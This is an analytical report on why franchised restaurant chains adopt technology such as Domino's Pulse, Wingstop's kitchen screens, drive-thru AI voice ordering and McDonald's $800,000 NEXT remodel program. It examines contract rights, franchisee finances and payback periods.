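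The appeals court's ruling let Domino's enforce the requirement under its existing contracts, without waiting for them to expire. If franchise contracts last ten years and expire at an even rate, a rule that applies only to new and renewed contracts reaches about a tenth of the outlets each year. Eighteen years after the ruling, practically all US stores must therefore be using Pulse.

According to Franchise Direct, a Domino's franchisee now pays $4,200 for the initial Pulse license, about $3,300 a year in software, vendor and connection charges, and $0.375 to Domino's on every digital order. A store with 100 digital orders a day would pay nearly $13,700 a year in order fees, about four times the fixed annual charges. On a $25 order, the fee is 1.5% of the sale, on top of a 5.5% royalty.

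Domino's charges franchisees a fee per order instead of a large one-off price, so a quiet store pays less than a busy one and fewer owners find the system too expensive for their size. The fee also gives Domino's a steady income to improve the software, without any single store having to finance the work. But franchisees have no other supplier to turn to if the fee rises.

### What headquarters may require

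The Bores decision settled the meaning of one clause under the laws of four states. It gave franchisors no general power to require purchases, so whether a franchisor can require them depends largely on how its contract is written.

Contracts can also limit fees. Wingstop's (2025) disclosure document for prospective franchisees sets the advertising contribution at 5.5% of sales, and part of that contribution supports digital and technology costs. Headquarters cannot raise it further unless the owners of at least 60% of the franchised US restaurants agree.

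The same document shows how headquarters can reward adoption with a lower royalty instead of cash. The royalty is normally 6%, but renewing franchisees pay 5% if they had committed to the chain's current till system and installed it by the end of 2016. On sales of $2.0 million, that saves $20,000 a year, or $200,000 over a ten-year renewal. Headquarters can easily check whether a franchisee met this condition, whereas the sales a new machine adds are hard to verify.

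The federal Franchise Rule requires franchisors to disclose their terms before a sale but does not limit how much they can require franchisees to spend. Some states also restrict what franchisors can require. New Jersey bars franchisors from imposing unreasonable standards of performance. Washington requires franchisors that restrict where franchisees buy to show that the restriction is reasonably necessary for a lawful business purpose. Indiana restricts exclusive purchasing requirements where comparable goods are available elsewhere, but exempts the main goods and services that the franchisor itself makes or trademarks.

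These laws test whether a demand is reasonable or whether the franchisee has a choice of supplier, and they set no general dollar limit. They probably protect franchisees better against an expensive rebuild with doubtful returns than against a modest charge for software that every outlet shares. The Domino's franchisees had also sued under Minnesota's franchise law, but the trial court dismissed that claim and they did not appeal.

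### How contracts have changed since 2009

*The Balance of Power in Franchising* (Atz, Eliason and colleagues, 2026) measures how much control franchise contracts give headquarters. The researchers collected 45,892 disclosure documents that about 4,500 US chains issued between 2009 and 2024. They used software to search each document for more than 20 kinds of provision, with rules built around key phrases. To check the rules, an assistant who had not seen them read 39 documents and recorded the same provisions by hand. The two methods agreed in 84% of cases, and the researchers revised the rules after studying the disagreements.

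The share of chains that require franchisees to share their sales data rose from 70% to about 90%, often through a data system that headquarters licenses to them. The share that can change the required mix of products during a contract rose from 50% to over 60%. The share that grant exclusive territories, which protect a franchisee from other outlets of the same brand, fell from more than half to around 20%.

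The trend was the same or stronger among 170 chains that the researchers could follow for the whole period, so new chains with stricter contracts do not explain it. The researchers did not find that franchisees got anything in return. Initial fees rose as control tightened, royalty rates stayed about the same, and chains did not grow faster. But the researchers could not see the profits of individual outlets, so they cannot rule out that tighter control made some franchisees richer. Their list of provisions also leans toward those that restrict franchisees.

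Contracts may overstate how much control headquarters uses day to day. In a survey of franchisees, 75% said they had an exclusive territory, but nearly all of their contracts let headquarters compete there. Some may have misunderstood their contracts, and some headquarters may never have used that right. The survey drew 309 usable responses, and at most about 1% of those contacted replied, so it is weak evidence about franchisees in general. Of the respondents, 61% said control had become more onerous.

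This probably speeds up the adoption of technology that headquarters orders and may slow the adoption of other technology. A franchisee without a protected territory has less reason to buy equipment that attracts new customers, because headquarters may open another outlet nearby and take some of them.

### When control makes headquarters an employer

Atz and colleagues note that franchisors get much of the control that comes with owning outlets without the capital costs or the obligations of an employer. They avoid those obligations only if the law treats the franchisee as the sole employer. If a court or regulator decides that headquarters also controls the staff, the franchisor can become a joint employer, which may make it liable for unpaid wages or require it to bargain with a union.

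Regulators and courts have disagreed about how much control makes a franchisor a joint employer of its franchisees' workers. In 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on unions, required substantial and direct control over matters such as pay, hiring and scheduling. In 2023 it adopted a wider test that also counted indirect control and control that a company had reserved in a contract but never used. A federal court in Texas struck down that test in March 2024, before it took effect.

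Under either test, the risk depends on what a system does. A compulsory till mostly records sales, whereas software that sets shifts, ranks workers or recommends dismissals comes much closer to the decisions that make a company an employer. At Wingstop, headquarters set the 10-minute standard and measures it, but franchisees put it into their own bonus schemes. If headquarters had set the bonuses itself, it would have been controlling pay. A cautious franchisor might therefore make a kitchen display compulsory but only recommend an AI scheduling tool. Each franchisee would then decide whether to use the tool, which could slow its spread even if it saved money.

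### Why the kiosks went differently

The McDonald's remodeling program that included self-order kiosks is a useful check on explanations for the faster cases.

| | Wingstop's Smart Kitchen | Domino's Pulse | McDonald's remodel with kiosks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchisee's initial cost | probably under $40,000 | $4,200 license today, plus hardware | about $193,500 on an average conversion, after a 55% contribution |
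| Work on the building | wiring and screens, overnight | computer installation | construction, sometimes a full rebuild |
| How headquarters got it installed | franchisees asked for it | contract right, upheld in court | contribution, then a later deadline |
| Time taken | under 10 months | 7 years from first company-run store to franchisees' deadline | about 6 years |

Cost is the clearest difference. Under the same assumptions as for the remodels (a 40% margin before royalty and a required payback of 3.5 years), a Wingstop franchisee who spent $40,000 would need to raise annual sales by about 1.7%. A McDonald's franchisee needed an increase of about 7.3%, even with headquarters paying more than half the cost.

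Based on the cost of the kiosks alone, McDonald's could have rolled them out much as Wingstop did its screens. A franchisee who paid the full cost of about $55,000 would have needed only about 2.1% more sales to cover it. The rollouts differed because the kiosks came with construction.

Healthy profits help win franchisees' agreement but do not guarantee it. Wingstop's franchisees could recover the cost of a restaurant in about two years, and they kept installing the system while sales were falling. McDonald's franchisees rebelled in a year that began, according to the company, with near-record cash flow. A franchisee with good earnings can pay for a $40,000 system out of a few months' income but often needs a loan to cover a $193,500 bill.

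Each of the three chains chose one standard design, which saved owners the work of comparing products. Standardization worked against McDonald's because owners thought one part of its design, the wall that hid the kitchen, was useless. Wingstop's package had fewer parts for owners to object to.

A clear contract right mattered most at Domino's, where some franchisees objected to a fairly cheap system because they distrusted the reason for it. Twelve plaintiffs, some of them companies, brought the lawsuit over that system, whereas nearly a quarter of McDonald's US franchisees attended the first meeting of dissenting owners there. A franchisor can fight a dozen owners in court, but even a strong contract would be of little use against so many, because the franchisor depends on them to keep the restaurants open.

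## AI order-taking at the drive-thru

Software that takes drive-thru orders is fairly easy to install, like Wingstop's kitchen screens, but it deals directly with customers, who notice its mistakes at once. Taco Bell and the fried-chicken chain Bojangles together had it in nearly 1,400 US restaurants by late 2026. By then, McDonald's had abandoned one trial and started another in five restaurants.

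### From speech to an order in the till

A microphone at the menu board picks up what the driver says, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The system then matches the words to items and options on that restaurant's menu. Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles and the hamburger chain Checkers & Rally's, says its software copes with accents, half-sentences and customers who change their minds. The software suggests extras and sends the finished order to the till, and the kitchen treats it like one keyed in by a cashier.

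Matching a customer's words to a menu is hard because a combo meal comes with default items. One tester wanted chili instead of fries, but the system kept the fries and the tester paid for an extra side.

According to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026), the Bojangles system already adjusts its suggestions for the time of day, the weather and the restaurant's stock. Under a new contract, it will also suggest items that are quick to prepare when the line is long.

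Employees step in when the system gets stuck. Bojangles reports a 98% success rate on more than a million orders a week, so about 20,000 orders a week go wrong in some way, or 40 per restaurant. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, an article that favors Hi Auto, cites 2025 tests by the research firm Intouch Insight, whose testers pose as customers. Employees intervened in 3% of orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. The tests covered only 120 visits across the three chains, so the Bojangles figure probably represents a single order.

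Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) sent shoppers on 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The software took at least part of the order on 92 visits, including 77 on which it took the whole order. On the other 28 visits an employee evidently took the whole order, so counting restaurants that have the system overstates how much they use it.

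PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), citing QSR magazine, reports that AI completed 40% of orders at the same three brands without an employee's help, double the previous year's rate. That is much lower than the rate from Intouch's counts, which is 64% of all visits, or 84% of visits where the software spoke to the customer. The two sources must define an employee intervention differently, so a franchisee estimating labor savings should ask which definition a supplier uses.

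### A monthly fee or an equipment purchase

A restaurant that already has a speaker, headsets and a modern till needs little new equipment for AI order-taking, so a supplier can charge by the month or by the order instead of selling a machine. Ellerson, the Taco Bell franchisee, by contrast, had to pay for the digital menu boards before they had brought in any revenue.

Suppose a voice system adds $40,000 a year in sales and saves $6,000 in labor. With a 40% margin and a 10% royalty, a single owner gains $22,000 a year and a franchisee $18,000. If the supplier sells the system for $70,000, the single owner recovers the price in 3.2 years and the franchisee in 3.9, so if both require payback within 3.5 years, only the single owner buys. If the supplier instead charges $1,250 a month, or $15,000 a year, both owners come out ahead in the first year. The supplier then waits more than four and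 a half years to collect $70,000, and it bears the loss if the system performs poorly and the owner cancels.

With a monthly fee, the franchisee doesn't need a loan, and a franchise contract with only two years left no longer matters much. But the franchisee still pays the royalty, so at $1,600 a month the franchisee would lose $1,200 a year, while the single owner would gain $2,800.

A flat fee also costs more per order at restaurants with fewer orders. Bojangles takes about 2,000 voice orders a week at each restaurant that has the system, or roughly 104,000 a year. Checkers & Rally's takes 1.1 million a month in total, which would be about 37,000 a year per restaurant if 360 restaurants had the system. A yearly fee of $15,000 would cost 14 cents per order at Bojangles and 41 cents at Checkers & Rally's. A fee per order, like the one Domino's charges for digital orders, avoids this difference.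 Wendy's general technology fee is in between, a flat yearly sum that depends on each restaurant's sales.

Prices for voice ordering are hard to find, but some companies have made claims about the gains. Presto, an early supplier, claimed savings of $3,000 a month per store, according to *Robots Work the Drive-Thru*. Wendy's said in early 2025 that better labor efficiency had raised profit margins at its company-run restaurants by 0.8 percentage points, according to Restaurant Business' *Wendy's is expanding its drive-thru AI test* (2025). For a restaurant with $2 million in annual sales, that is $16,000 a year, or about $1,300 a month. A fee of $1,500 a month would be half of Presto's claimed savings, but on Wendy's figure it would pay for itself only if the 0.8 points already allowed for the cost of the system or if larger orders made up the difference.

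### Where the chains stand

| Chain | Share of outlets franchised | First trial | Outlets with the system | Who pays at a franchised outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers & Rally's | about 69% in 2022 | 2021 | 350 in 2023; more than 360 planned by March 2027 | not known |
| Wendy's (US) | 93% | 2023 | more than 160 in May 2025; 500 to 600 planned by the end of that year | franchisee pays a technology fee; other terms not known |
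| Taco Bell (US) | nearly all | by 2024 | about 900 in August 2026 | franchisee, at least in part |
| Bojangles | mixed | before 2025 | nearly 500 in October 2026; 100 more planned by mid-2027 | not known |
| White Castle | almost none | 2020 | more than 100 drive-thru lanes planned by the end of 2024 | the company owns the outlets and pays |
| McDonald's (US) | 95% | by 2022 | 5 in 2026, after an earlier trial in more than 100 | not known |

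McDonald's spent two years testing a voice-ordering system with IBM and ended the trial in mid-2024. Fortune (2024) mentions several TikTok videos of the software getting orders wrong, though McDonald's said the work had given it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its future. A new test uses Google's technology and is part of a wider AI program for its restaurants, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's next evolution includes menu, service and technology upgrades*. Headquarters ended the first trial, so franchisees' reluctance to spend can't explain why McDonald's is behind.

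Wendy's also works with Google on AI order-taking. It started with four company-run restaurants in 2023 and planned to let franchisees test the system the following year, according to 1851 Franchise (2023). By May 2025 the system was in more than 160 restaurants, Restaurant Dive reported. To meet its December target, Wendy's would have had to install the system about twice as fast as it did that spring. The target also exceeded the number of company-run restaurants in the US, 423, so Wendy's could meet it only if franchisees installed the system too.

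Taco Bell has the most drive-thrus with AI order-taking, nearly 900, but it has more than 7,000 US restaurants, so only about one in eight uses the system. *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company is deepening its partnership with the supplier, Omilia.

Checkers & Rally's has used voice ordering longer than most chains. PYMNTS reported on December 3, 2026 that the system was taking 1.1 million orders a month and that the number needing an employee's help had fallen by half since January. The system can now switch between English and Spanish within an order.

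### What Yum's franchisees will pay for

Yum Brands owns Taco Bell and KFC, and agreed in June 2026 to sell Pizza Hut. About 1,500 franchisees run its 63,000 restaurants worldwide, an average of 42 each. In *How KFC and Taco Bell's top technologist is embracing AI and automation* (Kell, 2026), Yum's head of technology, Jim Dausch, said that unless Yum can prove a tool will raise sales or cut food waste enough to pay for itself, "the franchisee is going to kind of resist."

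Self-order kiosks have passed that test more often than voice AI has. They are in about two-thirds of Yum's restaurants worldwide, and Dausch said customers consistently spend more at them than when they order in person. Kiosks have had longer to spread and don't have to understand speech, so their wider use doesn't measure franchisees' opinion of voice AI. The spread of kiosks does show that owners who run nearly all of a company's restaurants will install a machine when they can see its effect on sales.

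Dausch called the voice system a "learning journey" and said Yum had changed it to smooth the handover between software and staff. Yum has also turned down some purchases. Dausch has not yet found a use for robots that is worth pursuing, and he thinks software suppliers charge too much for AI features, partly because of the cost of chips. Restaurants that rent their software are exposed to price increases that they would not face on a machine they had already paid off.

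Voice ordering may reduce staff turnover, which would especially benefit franchisees. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that employees at restaurants with the system quit less often because nobody has to take every order over a headset. Wharton Magazine puts average turnover among Taco Bell staff like Ellerson's at more than 100% a year, so hiring and training are a constant expense. A franchisee keeps all of any savings from lower turnover. However, Taco Bell has an interest in reporting good results, and the restaurants that installed the system first may already have been better run.

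### A franchisee with no money to spend

Some franchisees could not pay for new technology even if they were sure it worked. Meritage Hospitality Group runs 314 Wendy's restaurants in 15 states (QSR Web, *Major Wendy's franchisee Meritage Hospitality files for Chapter 11*, 2026), almost 6% of all franchised Wendy's in the United States. It filed for bankruptcy protection on September 17, 2026, to stop Wendy's from ending its franchise agreements (Betz, *Major Wendy's franchisee files for bankruptcy*, 2026). It owes Wendy's $25 million (WTAG, *Wendy's Franchisee Meritage Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*, 2026), or about $80,000 per restaurant.

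Gritton (2026), in *Inside Meritage Hospitality's bankruptcy*, lists falling sales, soaring beef costs and the dispute with Wendy's as the pressures behind the filing, but not technology. Meritage lost $10.6 million from operations in the first three months of 2026, including $4.5 million in one-time charges for closures and restructuring (Index.vn, 2026). The remaining $6.1 million comes to roughly $6,400 a month for each restaurant. Voice ordering would have covered less than half of that loss even if it had saved the $3,000 a month that Presto claimed.

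Meritage is an extreme case, but Wendy's franchisees in general had little money to spare. Their sales fell by about 6% on average in 2025, and their profit before interest, tax and depreciation fell by 2.7 percentage points to 9.3% of sales, according to Barchart (2026). At that margin, a restaurant with $2 million in sales would have had $186,000 left for loan repayments, taxes and new equipment. The 0.8-point gain that Wendy's reported from voice ordering would offset less than a third of the fall in margin.

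A franchisor can't ensure that AI order-taking spreads just by requiring it. Nixon Peabody (2026), a law firm, describes a Burger King franchisee with 57 restaurants that filed for bankruptcy in April 2025, after the franchisor had declared it in default on all its agreements over unfinished remodels. The franchisee had $179,000 in cash and $77.9 million in liabilities. Such an owner could more easily afford a monthly fee for AI order-taking than a remodel, but a supplier that has to install the system before collecting any money has reason to avoid customers who may soon be bankrupt.

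### Accuracy, customers and tills

Franchisees' finances are one explanation for the slow spread of voice ordering. There are others that would apply to any owner.

The software used to make more mistakes than employees did. In Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), restaurants with voice AI trailed on accuracy in 2025 but led in 2026, when they got 90.8% of orders right, up from 82.5%. The figure across all 13 chains in the main study was 89.3%. Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat part of their order. The improvement in accuracy is ten more correct orders out of 120, so some of it could be luck, but it fits the fall in interventions at Checkers & Rally's. Poor accuracy is a good explanation for delays up to about 2025, but a weaker one for delays from now on.

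In the same study, visits took 5 minutes 14 seconds at restaurants with voice AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same brands in the main study, which casts doubt on the promise of faster service. Service in an early Wendy's test in Columbus was 22 seconds faster than the regional average, according to Fortune (2024). If the system doesn't shorten the queue, the owner's return has to come from labor savings and larger orders. The software suggested an extra item on 79% of visits, about 20 percentage points more often than staff at the same brands.

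Customers say they dislike AI order-taking. *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) cites a survey by the advisory firm Metrigy in which about 80% of consumers preferred a human order taker. Businesses thought that about 40% of consumers preferred AI, but only 22% did. Yet 94.2% of Intouch's mystery shoppers were satisfied with their visit to a restaurant with voice AI, slightly more than the 93.8% across all chains. Mystery shoppers are paid and may be more patient than hungry customers, but the results suggest that people mind the software less when they use it than they do in principle. Customers' dislike also can't explain why only some outlets of a chain have the system, unless customers differ a great deal between outlets.

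Connecting the system to the till is a harder problem to solve. Bojangles already had voice ordering in hundreds of restaurants when it announced a new link to its till software, meant to fix delays and unreliable connections. At Yum, a typical restaurant was dealing with up to 30 software suppliers, Kell reports, and Yum built its own platform, Byte, to replace them. The problem is partly due to ownership. A company that runs all its outlets can choose one till and connect the voice system to it once. Where franchisees have chosen different tills, the supplier may have to repeat the work for each, much as pump makers had to certify many combinations of equipment. A chain that made one system compulsory, as Domino's did, has already removed most of this problem.

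### Did company-run restaurants move faster?

Within chains, company-run restaurants adopted AI order-taking sooner than franchised ones. Checkers & Rally's provides the best comparison. After a four-month pilot in 2021, it planned to install voice ordering in all of its roughly 260 company-run restaurants during 2022, according to Chain Store Age's *Checkers & Rally's rolling out automated voice ordering at the drive-thru*. Digital Transactions' *Restaurant Chain Checkers Rolls Out an AI-based Voice Ordering System* gives a total of 836 restaurants, so about 576 were franchised. In 2023 the system was in 350 restaurants. If those included every company-run restaurant, they also included about 90 franchised ones, or 16% of the franchised total.

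That gap has probably not closed. The chain's goal of just over 360 restaurants by March 2027 is barely higher than the number it reported in 2023, although the software has improved since. Accuracy alone would not explain that pattern. Franchised restaurants may be less busy, which makes a flat fee harder to justify. A handful of franchisees were using another supplier's system in 2023, so the gap in voice ordering of any kind was somewhat smaller. The company may also have bought or sold restaurants. Still, 100% against 16% within a year or two is a large difference for a technology that needs no construction.

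Wendy's followed the same order and started with its own restaurants. Wendy's (2026) told investors that sales at its company-run US restaurants did better than the US system as a whole by 2.8 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026. That gap doesn't measure the effect of voice ordering, because those restaurants were also getting kiosks and digital menu boards, and they differ from franchised restaurants in location and management. Wendy's annual report for 2025 lists its dependence on franchisees among the risks to its ability to "respond and adapt to market changes."

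Comparing whole chains gives a less clear answer. White Castle owns almost all of its roughly 350 restaurants and started testing in 2020, before any other chain in the table. In 2023 it announced a plan to reach more than 100 drive-thru lanes by the end of 2024, less than a third of its restaurants after four years. That is a larger share than Taco Bell or Wendy's has reached, but Bojangles, which has both franchised and company-run outlets, has gone further. White Castle had no franchisees to persuade and still moved cautiously, probably because the software of the early 2020s wasn't good enough to use everywhere.

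## McDonald's 2026 plan for AI in its restaurants

In 2026 McDonald's combined AI, new kitchens and new building designs in a program called NEXT, which costs about $800,000 per US restaurant. That is nearly twice the average for the remodels that brought in self-order kiosks, and by October franchisees were objecting again. The voice-ordering test in five restaurants is a small part of the program.

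### What the program includes

Kempczinski (2026) announced NEXT on June 1 in *Our Next Era of Growth & Productivity*, a message to the whole McDonald's system. He called it "the what" and told the system's members they would "write the how" to suit their own markets.

The AI part of the plan is ArchIQ, software that McDonald's describes as an operating system for restaurants. It automates tasks such as drive-thru ordering, according to KSL's *McDonald's lays out $8.5 billion franchisee support plan*. Restaurant Business reports that McDonald's also wants it to make kitchens more efficient and cut unnecessary work so that staff have more time for customers.

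The rest of the restaurant program consists of simpler operations and new designs. McDonald's showed a new restaurant design at its June convention and offered it to franchisees with upcoming remodels. It also plans its biggest menu upgrade ever, with hand-breaded chicken, fresher coffee and larger burgers, according to MarketWatch's *McDonald's new bet on chicken hits a snag* (2026). The new food affects kitchen costs, because hand-breaded chicken will probably need different fryers, drains and exhaust hoods.

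McDonald's published the financial details on September 23, the day of its investor conference. A month earlier, it had missed forecasts for US sales growth, according to Reuters' *McDonald's outlines US$8.5 billion plan to support franchisees* (2026), and named Skye Anderson as the new head of its US business.

### How McDonald's will pay its share

McDonald's committed about $8.5 billion to supporting franchisees through 2036, including about $5 billion by 2030 (Estrada, 2026, *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a productivity makeover*). The money is for restaurants worldwide, according to CBS News' *McDonald's pushes $8.5 billion modernization with more tech and hand-breaded chicken*, so US franchisees will get only part of it.

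The support comes mainly as capital contributions, which McDonald's calls "capital partnering", and rent relief. McDonald's expects to spend $1.5 billion to $2 billion on capital partnering to speed up the rollout, on top of about $3 billion a year in ordinary capital spending from 2027 to 2030. If all the capital contributions fall within the $5 billion, about $3 billion to $3.5 billion is left for rent relief by 2030. The remaining $3.5 billion, due between 2031 and 2036, is probably mostly rent relief too.

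McDonald's, which rents restaurant buildings to its franchisees, ties rent relief to modernization (Maister 2026, *McDonald's Next Plan Ties Rent Relief to Restaurant Modernization*). US franchisees paid about 14% of their sales in rent and royalties in 2018, and franchisees have told Restaurant Business that rent alone can be 15% to 19% at new restaurants. At a restaurant with $4 million in sales, a rent cut equal to 1% of sales would save $40,000 a year. Wingstop similarly charged a lower royalty to renewing franchisees who had installed its till system.

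Rent relief lets McDonald's spread the cost over several years, but the franchisee has to pay the builders at the start. A cut in percentage rent is also worth more to a busy restaurant than to a quiet one, although the building work may cost both the same.

### Eight years or four

McDonald's expects NEXT to bring gross efficiency gains of about 2.5% of a restaurant's sales. It values them at roughly $100,000 a year in cash for the average US restaurant, according to QSR Web's *McDonald's commits $8.5B to restaurant modernization* (2026). At that rate, a restaurant would take eight years to recover $800,000.

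The company estimates that franchisees will recover their investment, net of its support, in about four years. If the $100,000 a year is their only gain, each would be paying about $400,000, or half the cost, and McDonald's would be paying the rest.

The $100,000 almost certainly comes entirely from the efficiency gain and includes no added sales. It equals 2.5% of $4.0 million, a plausible figure for the average US restaurant's yearly sales after several years of rising prices (the average was $2.9 million in the company's 2020 fact sheet).

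The four-year estimate is harder to interpret because neither QSR Web nor Reuters specifies whether McDonald's based it on savings alone. Both report it right after the efficiency gain, which suggests that McDonald's did. The table shows how much support the estimate would imply if McDonald's had also counted added sales. It assumes $4 million in current sales, a 40% margin on added sales before rent and royalty, and a combined rent and royalty of 14%, and it treats the support as cash paid at the start.

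| Sales gain counted | Franchisee's yearly gain | Outlay recovered in four years | Support needed from McDonald's | Time for McDonald's to recover its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | never |
| 2% | $120,800 | $483,200 | $316,800 | 28 years |
| 5% | $152,000 | $608,000 | $192,000 | 6.9 years |

McDonald's collects a share of sales, so the support gains it only better buildings unless it raises sales or prevents them from falling. The company must therefore be counting on higher sales, even if they are not in its four-year estimate. Its other targets also suggest this. Estrada reports that McDonald's expects new restaurants to add nearly 2.5% to total sales in 2027 but only about 2% by 2030, so existing restaurants will have to supply more of the growth. Kempczinski, however, told investors that he expected customer traffic across the industry to be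 flat in the company's wholly owned markets while inflation stayed high.

McDonald's $8.5 billion worldwide budget could cover $400,000 in support for each franchised US restaurant if the work abroad is cheaper or the company does less of it. McDonald's has about 13,500 US restaurants, 95% of them franchised, according to its release *McDonald's Invests $4 Million in Chicago Nonprofits*. Supporting the franchised ones at that level would cost $5.1 billion, or 60% of the budget, although the United States has less than 30% of the chain's restaurants. If McDonald's instead divided the $8.5 billion equally among all its franchised restaurants worldwide, each would get about $195,000. A US franchisee would then need 6.1 years to recover the rest of the cost from savings, or a sales gain of about 5% to recover it in four years.

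### Cash at the start or lower rent later

The form of the support also changes the payback period. Suppose McDonald's gives a restaurant $400,000 in total and the franchisee gains $100,000 a year from the new equipment.

| How McDonald's pays the $400,000 | Franchisee's initial outlay | Yearly gain, including rent relief | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in cash at the start | $400,000 | $100,000 | 4.0 years |
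| All as rent relief over four years | $800,000 | $200,000 | 4.0 years |
| Half in cash, half as rent relief over ten years | $600,000 | $120,000 | 5.0 years |
| All as rent relief over ten years | $800,000 | $140,000 | 5.7 years |

If 35% of the support were cash and the rest were rent relief spread over ten years, McDonald's would have to give each restaurant about $656,000 to shorten the payback period to four years. That would cost $8.4 billion for all franchised US restaurants, almost the entire worldwide budget. The four-year estimate therefore makes sense only if McDonald's gives more of the rent relief in the early years, counts some added sales, or expects many US restaurants not to take part.

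The savings could also be smaller than $100,000. McDonald's calls the 250 basis points a gross gain and expects "most" of it to reach restaurant profits over time. If a franchisee kept 80%, the savings would be $80,000 a year, and a net outlay of $400,000 would take five years to recover. Hand-breaded chicken could also reduce the savings, because franchisees expect it to need more labor. Four extra hours a day at $20 an hour would cost $29,200 a year.

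### What franchisees objected to in October and November

On October 8, two weeks after the investor conference, *McDonald's navigates pushback over Next initiatives* (Littman, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the cost of the Next upgrade had surprised franchisees. On October 11, *McDonald's Franchisees May Push To Cut $800,000 NEXT Upgrade Costs by 20-40%* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported a Wall Street analyst's forecast that franchisees would negotiate the price down, amid worries about debt, uncertain returns and delayed tours of the prototype restaurant.

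A 20% cut would lower the cost to $640,000, which the savings would repay in 6.4 years without support from McDonald's. A 40% cut would lower it to $480,000 and the payback period to 4.8 years. If McDonald's still covered half the cost, franchisees would recover their share in 3.2 or 2.4 years. A cheaper design would also help McDonald's, which could provide less support for the same payback period. But if the cut came from dropping labor-saving equipment, the $100,000 in annual savings would shrink too.

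Franchisees gave Peter Saleh, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, more detailed objections in conversations behind a note that MarketWatch reported on October 27. They said that McDonald's had too few test restaurants to inspire confidence and had not explained enough about how it would share the cost. Saleh estimated that a remodel would probably cost more than $1 million. The franchisees expected the equipment for hand-breaded chicken alone to require a six-figure investment and close a restaurant for several days. They called the chicken plan "doomed for failure", partly because the birds are too large and the meat is tough.

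MarketWatch notes that franchisees tend to be irritable in analyst surveys, and Saleh's conversations are a small, informal sample. Some of the same franchisees thought McDonald's could not match the chicken chains Chick-fil-A and Raising Cane's without breading its chicken by hand. They also praised the new drinks, which make up about 2% of sales and attract customers who spend 40% to 50% more than average. So their complaints are not a refusal to spend on anything new.

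By late November the estimate was still $800,000. QSR Web's *McDonald's franchisees push back against $800K restaurant upgrades* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that operators wanted clearer information about the returns before committing, and that the total could reach $1.2 million with regularly scheduled remodels.

The extra $400,000 matters more for borrowing than for the payback calculation. A franchisee who would have had to remodel anyway should compare the $100,000 in savings with the additional $800,000 only, but the bank has to lend against the whole bill. On the same terms as the earlier loan example, five years at 10%, repayments would be about $105,500 a year on $400,000, slightly more than the savings, and $211,000 a year on $800,000. Stretching the larger loan to ten years would lower the repayments to about $130,000 a year, so the franchisee would still need at least $30,000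 a year in rent relief or profit from added sales to cover them.

McDonald's has answered mainly with its estimate of the return. Its finance chief, Ian Borden, told investors that the strategy was "designed to generate attractive returns for franchisees and shareholders", and the company cited its estimated four-year payback period as evidence. It did not respond to MarketWatch's request for comment on the BTIG note. The estimate does not address the objection about test restaurants, because it is an average forecast for 13,500 restaurants, and owners have little basis for judging it without results from some that have finished the work.

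Estrada reports that McDonald's shares fell by as much as 6.5% on the day of the conference, amid shareholder concerns about when the benefits would come and how well the company would carry out the plan. More generous support would ease the franchisees' concerns at the shareholders' expense. McDonald's has also promised investors an operating margin in the low-to-mid 50% range by 2030, up from an adjusted 46.9% in 2025. Rent relief would make that target harder to reach, because rent is one of the company's main sources of income.

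### How much of the cost is AI

McDonald's quotes one price, $800,000, for the whole package, so any figure for the AI alone is a guess based on similar technology. Wingstop's franchisees probably paid less than $40,000 for their kitchen screens, and McDonald's own kiosks cost $50,000 to $60,000 per restaurant in 2016. If ArchIQ needed $100,000 of screens, sensors, computers and installation, that would be an eighth of the total. McDonald's might also charge for the software through the technology fees that franchisees already pay, which would make part of the cost a running expense outside the $800,000.

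Most of the bill is therefore probably for kitchen equipment and building work. The chicken equipment alone could account for $100,000 or more, though McDonald's is still testing the product and the $800,000 may not include that equipment.

The savings are just as hard to divide. Suppose, as an invented example, that ArchIQ costs $100,000 and saves $30,000 a year, while everything else costs $700,000 and saves $70,000 a year. ArchIQ would pay for itself in 3.3 years and the rest in ten. A franchisee who requires a payback within 3.5 years would buy ArchIQ without support and refuse the rest. If the two were sold only as a bundle, the payback would take eight years, and without support the franchisee would refuse the AI as well.

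McDonald's may have good reasons to combine AI with building work. AI that manages a kitchen may work better with new equipment, and one period of construction is less disruptive than two. If the AI has the better return, bundling the two also makes the building work look more attractive. But if they are bundled, a dispute about fryers or floor plans can delay the software, as the argument over a wall delayed kiosks in 2019. McDonald's avoided this problem with its menu-board software that year by installing it separately.

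### What would show a delay by 2030

The September announcement scheduled $5 billion of the spending by 2030 and the rest by 2036. If spending were proportional to the number of restaurants finished, about 59% of the restaurants would be done by the end of 2030. Rent relief continues after a restaurant reopens, so the share would probably have to be higher for spending to reach $5 billion by then.

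Two reference paths help in judging the pace, and both assume that work begins in earnest in January 2027. The first repeats the pace of the kiosk program from 2017 to 2020. The second assumes that franchisees adopt NEXT only during scheduled remodels, which are set at every ten years per restaurant for illustration.

| Date | Share of US restaurants at the kiosk program's pace | Share if owners wait for a scheduled remodel |
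|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 18% | 10% |
| End of 2028 | 50% | 20% |
| End of 2029 | about 70% | 30% |
| End of 2030 | at least 80% | 40% |

A share near 20% at the end of 2028 would suggest the support was not persuading franchisees to start early. A share near 50% would mean they had accepted the terms, despite a higher price than last time. At the end of 2030, a share under about 40% would clearly indicate delay, and one above 60% would be roughly in line with the budget.

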